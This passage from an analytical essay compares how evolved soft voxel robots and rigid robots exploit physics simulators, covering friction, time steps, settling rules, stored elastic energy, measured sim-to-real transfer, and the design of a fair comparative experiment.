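Sims's simulator kept penetration below a set tolerance, while Hiller and Lipson allowed deep penetration to make their simulation faster. Rigid blocks have no internal springs to simulate, so rigid-body engines can take longer time steps. Taylor and Massey's step, for example, was about 110 times longer than the one in the 2019 silicone study. A voxel robot also stands on a floor as soft as its own feet, and that floor can return energy to the robot even when the code has no bug.

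The body can also affect the accuracy of its own simulation. Taylor and Massey used one time step for every creature, and Sims's program shortened the step when a creature's movement became hard to follow. In both accounts of the voxel rule, the step depends on how the body is built. Evolution selects the body, so it can also select a less accurate simulation. This is the clearest structural difference between the two records, though a programmer could remove it by giving every body the same short step.

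Friction differs too. A rigid box usually rests on a few corners or edges, but a flat-bottomed voxel robot ten voxels wide and long touches the floor at 100 points. Voxelyze records whether each voxel is stuck or sliding, and every change in the body's shape moves load from some voxels to others.

Having many ground contacts can make a gait less sensitive to errors in friction. With the silicone study's coefficients of 1 for static friction and 0.5 for sliding, a body of weight W that slides one of two equally loaded feet meets 0.25W of resistance, and the other foot can hold 0.5W, twice as much. If the body instead slides one of ten equally loaded rows of voxels, it meets 0.05W of resistance, and the other nine rows can hold 0.9W, 18 times as much. The wider body will probably still move in the right direction if the coefficients are somewhat wrong. The silicone robots were at most two voxels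 wide, so they had almost none of this protection.

### Falling over and springing open

Sims kept creatures from scoring points by falling. He first simulated each one without friction or muscle forces until its centre of mass stopped sinking, and only then began scoring.

The silicone study used a fixed settling period of 0.25 seconds. This suits bodies 2 cm tall, since a thin rigid rod of that height, released 1° off vertical, takes about 0.19 seconds to fall. A 10 cm rod takes about 0.43 seconds and would still be falling when scoring started. Sims's rule avoids the problem because its settling period lasts as long as each body needs.

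A settling period before scoring does not prevent a robot from standing steadily and then using its muscles to tip itself over once scoring begins. But a tower that pivots on its foot as it falls moves its centre of mass forward only once, by about half its height. Cheney and colleagues measured distance from the start of the simulation, and in their ten-voxel grid such a fall covers about half a body length. Their median winner covered nearly four body lengths, so a robot could not have won by falling alone.

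Soft bodies can also store energy when squeezed or bent and release it later. Voxelyze bodies normally start with none stored this way, because they begin on a regular lattice with the beams at their resting length. Their weight adds very little. With the silicone study's stiffness and the inferred mass of 1 kg per voxel, one voxel resting on another shortens the beam between them by 0.1 mm, which stores enough energy to lift a voxel by 0.05 mm.

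The timing of the muscles could supply much more energy. If evolution can set each muscle's timing separately, a muscle may start partway through its cycle, so its resting length jumps when the clock starts. With the same stiffness, a jump of 1 mm stores 0.05 joules in a single beam, enough to lift a 1 kg voxel by 5 mm. A body that released this energy at the right angle would get an extra hop at the start of the trial. Letting the body settle with its muscles switched off does not prevent this, because the jump happens when they switch on.

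In the silicone study, Kriegman and colleagues avoided the jump by making all the muscles swell together on a sine wave that started at zero. They report no test for stored elastic energy. Researchers could check for it by starting the muscles gradually or ignoring the distance covered in the first few cycles.

Taylor and Massey's unfolding creatures are the closest rigid-body parallel. Their joints were driven by motors rather than springs, but they too gained distance once and then stopped. As an alternative measure, Taylor and Massey tried the distance moved by the body part that moved least. This gives a score of zero to a creature that unfolds while one foot stays put, but barely lowers a walker's score. It would work equally well for voxel robots.

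A soft robot that stores and returns elastic energy is using a valid strategy as long as its own muscles supplied the energy. Tendons also store energy and return it at every stride.

### Rigid robots on a real floor

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000), Lipson and Pollack evolved robots made of bars, linear motors and artificial neurons. They started with 200 empty designs, ran evolution for 300 to 600 generations, and scored each robot by the net distance its centre of mass moved in 12 cycles of its neural network. A 3D printer then made selected winners in one piece, including the joints, so people only had to snap in the motors.

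Lipson and Pollack's simulator treated each frame as a balanced pose, adjusting the body to minimize the sum of its elastic energy, its gravitational energy and a penalty for penetration. No momentum carried over between frames, so a robot could not jump or gain energy by bouncing on the floor. The simulator also included static friction and some random noise, which they added partly to help designs work in the real world.

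They built three robots. The tetrahedron bent like a hinge and pushed a central bar against the floor. The arrow pushed with two side limbs while drawing in its central body, then did the reverse. The pusher drove a motorised bar down onto the floor from a raised body. The physical robots were smaller than the simulated ones, so the comparison uses distances corrected for scale.

| Robot | Simulated distance (cm) | Measured distance, corrected for scale (cm) | Measured distance, uncorrected (cm) | Share of prediction |
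|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 | Almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 | 27% |

All three robots moved as the simulation had predicted. Lipson and Pollack attribute the two shortfalls to slipping limbs and conclude that their friction model was unrealistic.

The tetrahedron travelled the shortest distance in simulation but the furthest on the floor. The further a robot went in simulation, the smaller the fraction of that distance it covered once built, as expected if selection favoured designs whose performance the friction model overestimated. Three robots would show this order by chance one time in six, so the pattern is only weak evidence. Rerunning the simulations of all three designs with less grip would test this explanation. Until someone does, the arrow and the pusher belong with the failed transfers that nobody has shown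 to be exploits.

The errors for rigid and soft robots overlap. Among the soft robots, the foam robot was within 15% of its prediction, while the shape-changing robot rolled at a quarter of its predicted speed and crawled at about a ninth. The worst rigid robot achieved 27% of its prediction, close to the rolling result. The two best silicone robots failed differently, by reversing direction. Both the silicone robots and Lipson and Pollack's robots moved too slowly for momentum to matter much, so friction is the most likely cause of the errors in each case.

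### Harder to simulate, but more forgiving?

In the silicone study, Kriegman and colleagues gave reasons to expect the gap between simulation and reality to be either wider or narrower for soft robots than for rigid ones, and left the question open. Soft bodies are harder to simulate, design and control precisely, whereas by 2019 engineers could tune a simulator for a rigid robot until a controller worked as well on the real machine as it did in simulation. But a soft foot or gripper moulds itself to whatever it touches, so the simulator does not need to get the exact shape of the contact right.

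The argument that soft bodies tolerate simulator errors is strong when the error concerns shape. If a real floor has a 1 mm bump that the simulator lacks, a rigid foot rocks on it and may lose its grip, while a soft foot deforms around it and keeps working. Softness does not help when the simulator uses the wrong rule for how strongly a contact grips.

Softness may worsen the error of leaving contact area out of the friction model, because a soft muscle changes its contact area every time it swells, as in the two-footed crawler. A rigid foot's contact area often changes little during a step, so a well-chosen friction coefficient can partly make up for the omission. For crawling on a dry surface, the evidence so far favours the view that soft bodies are harder to simulate than rigid ones. The best evidence against this view is the frog-cell crawler, which kept its predicted heading, but it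 moved on wet gel under water.

Evidence from comparing built robots is also limited for rigid bodies. Kriegman and colleagues list 24 earlier studies that moved a simulated design or controller to a physical robot, and 15 of them used only one body. Single-body studies can show whether a controller transfers, but not whether a simulator correctly predicts which bodies work well.

### Why the records do not give a rate

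The ten cases in the table come from seven projects, each with its own simulator or its own version of one. The projects used different measures of success, including speed, jump height, distance in body lengths, and distance in a fixed number of muscle cycles. Researchers have left many exploits of both kinds unreported, and soft ones may be easier to miss. A toppling tower is obvious on video, but soft bodies wobble anyway, so a little extra motion from a simulator error looks normal.

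No published experiment seems to evolve soft and rigid bodies in one engine and count the exploits in each. The software tools in Kriegman and colleagues' 2017 paper gave researchers similar Python interfaces for both kinds of robot, but ran the rigid robots in the Open Dynamics Engine and the soft ones in Voxelyze. The soft-robot package also included several versions of Voxelyze, modified for different projects. *Automated design of soft-rigid hybrid robots for dynamic locomotion* (2026) concerns robots that combine soft and rigid parts, not whether one kind exploits simulators more than the other.

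Adding very stiff voxels to Voxelyze would not be a fair test. Voxelyze would simulate the near-rigid robots with a much shorter time step and a much stiffer floor, so any difference in exploits might come from the more accurate simulation rather than the bodies.

A fair experiment would simulate all bodies on the same floor, score them the same way and use the short time step that the stiffest body needs. Researchers would then rerun each winner with half that time step and count those that travelled less than half as far, which would catch exploits that depend on the time step. If 5% of rigid winners and 15% of soft ones failed the rerun, the experiment would need about 140 evolutionary runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
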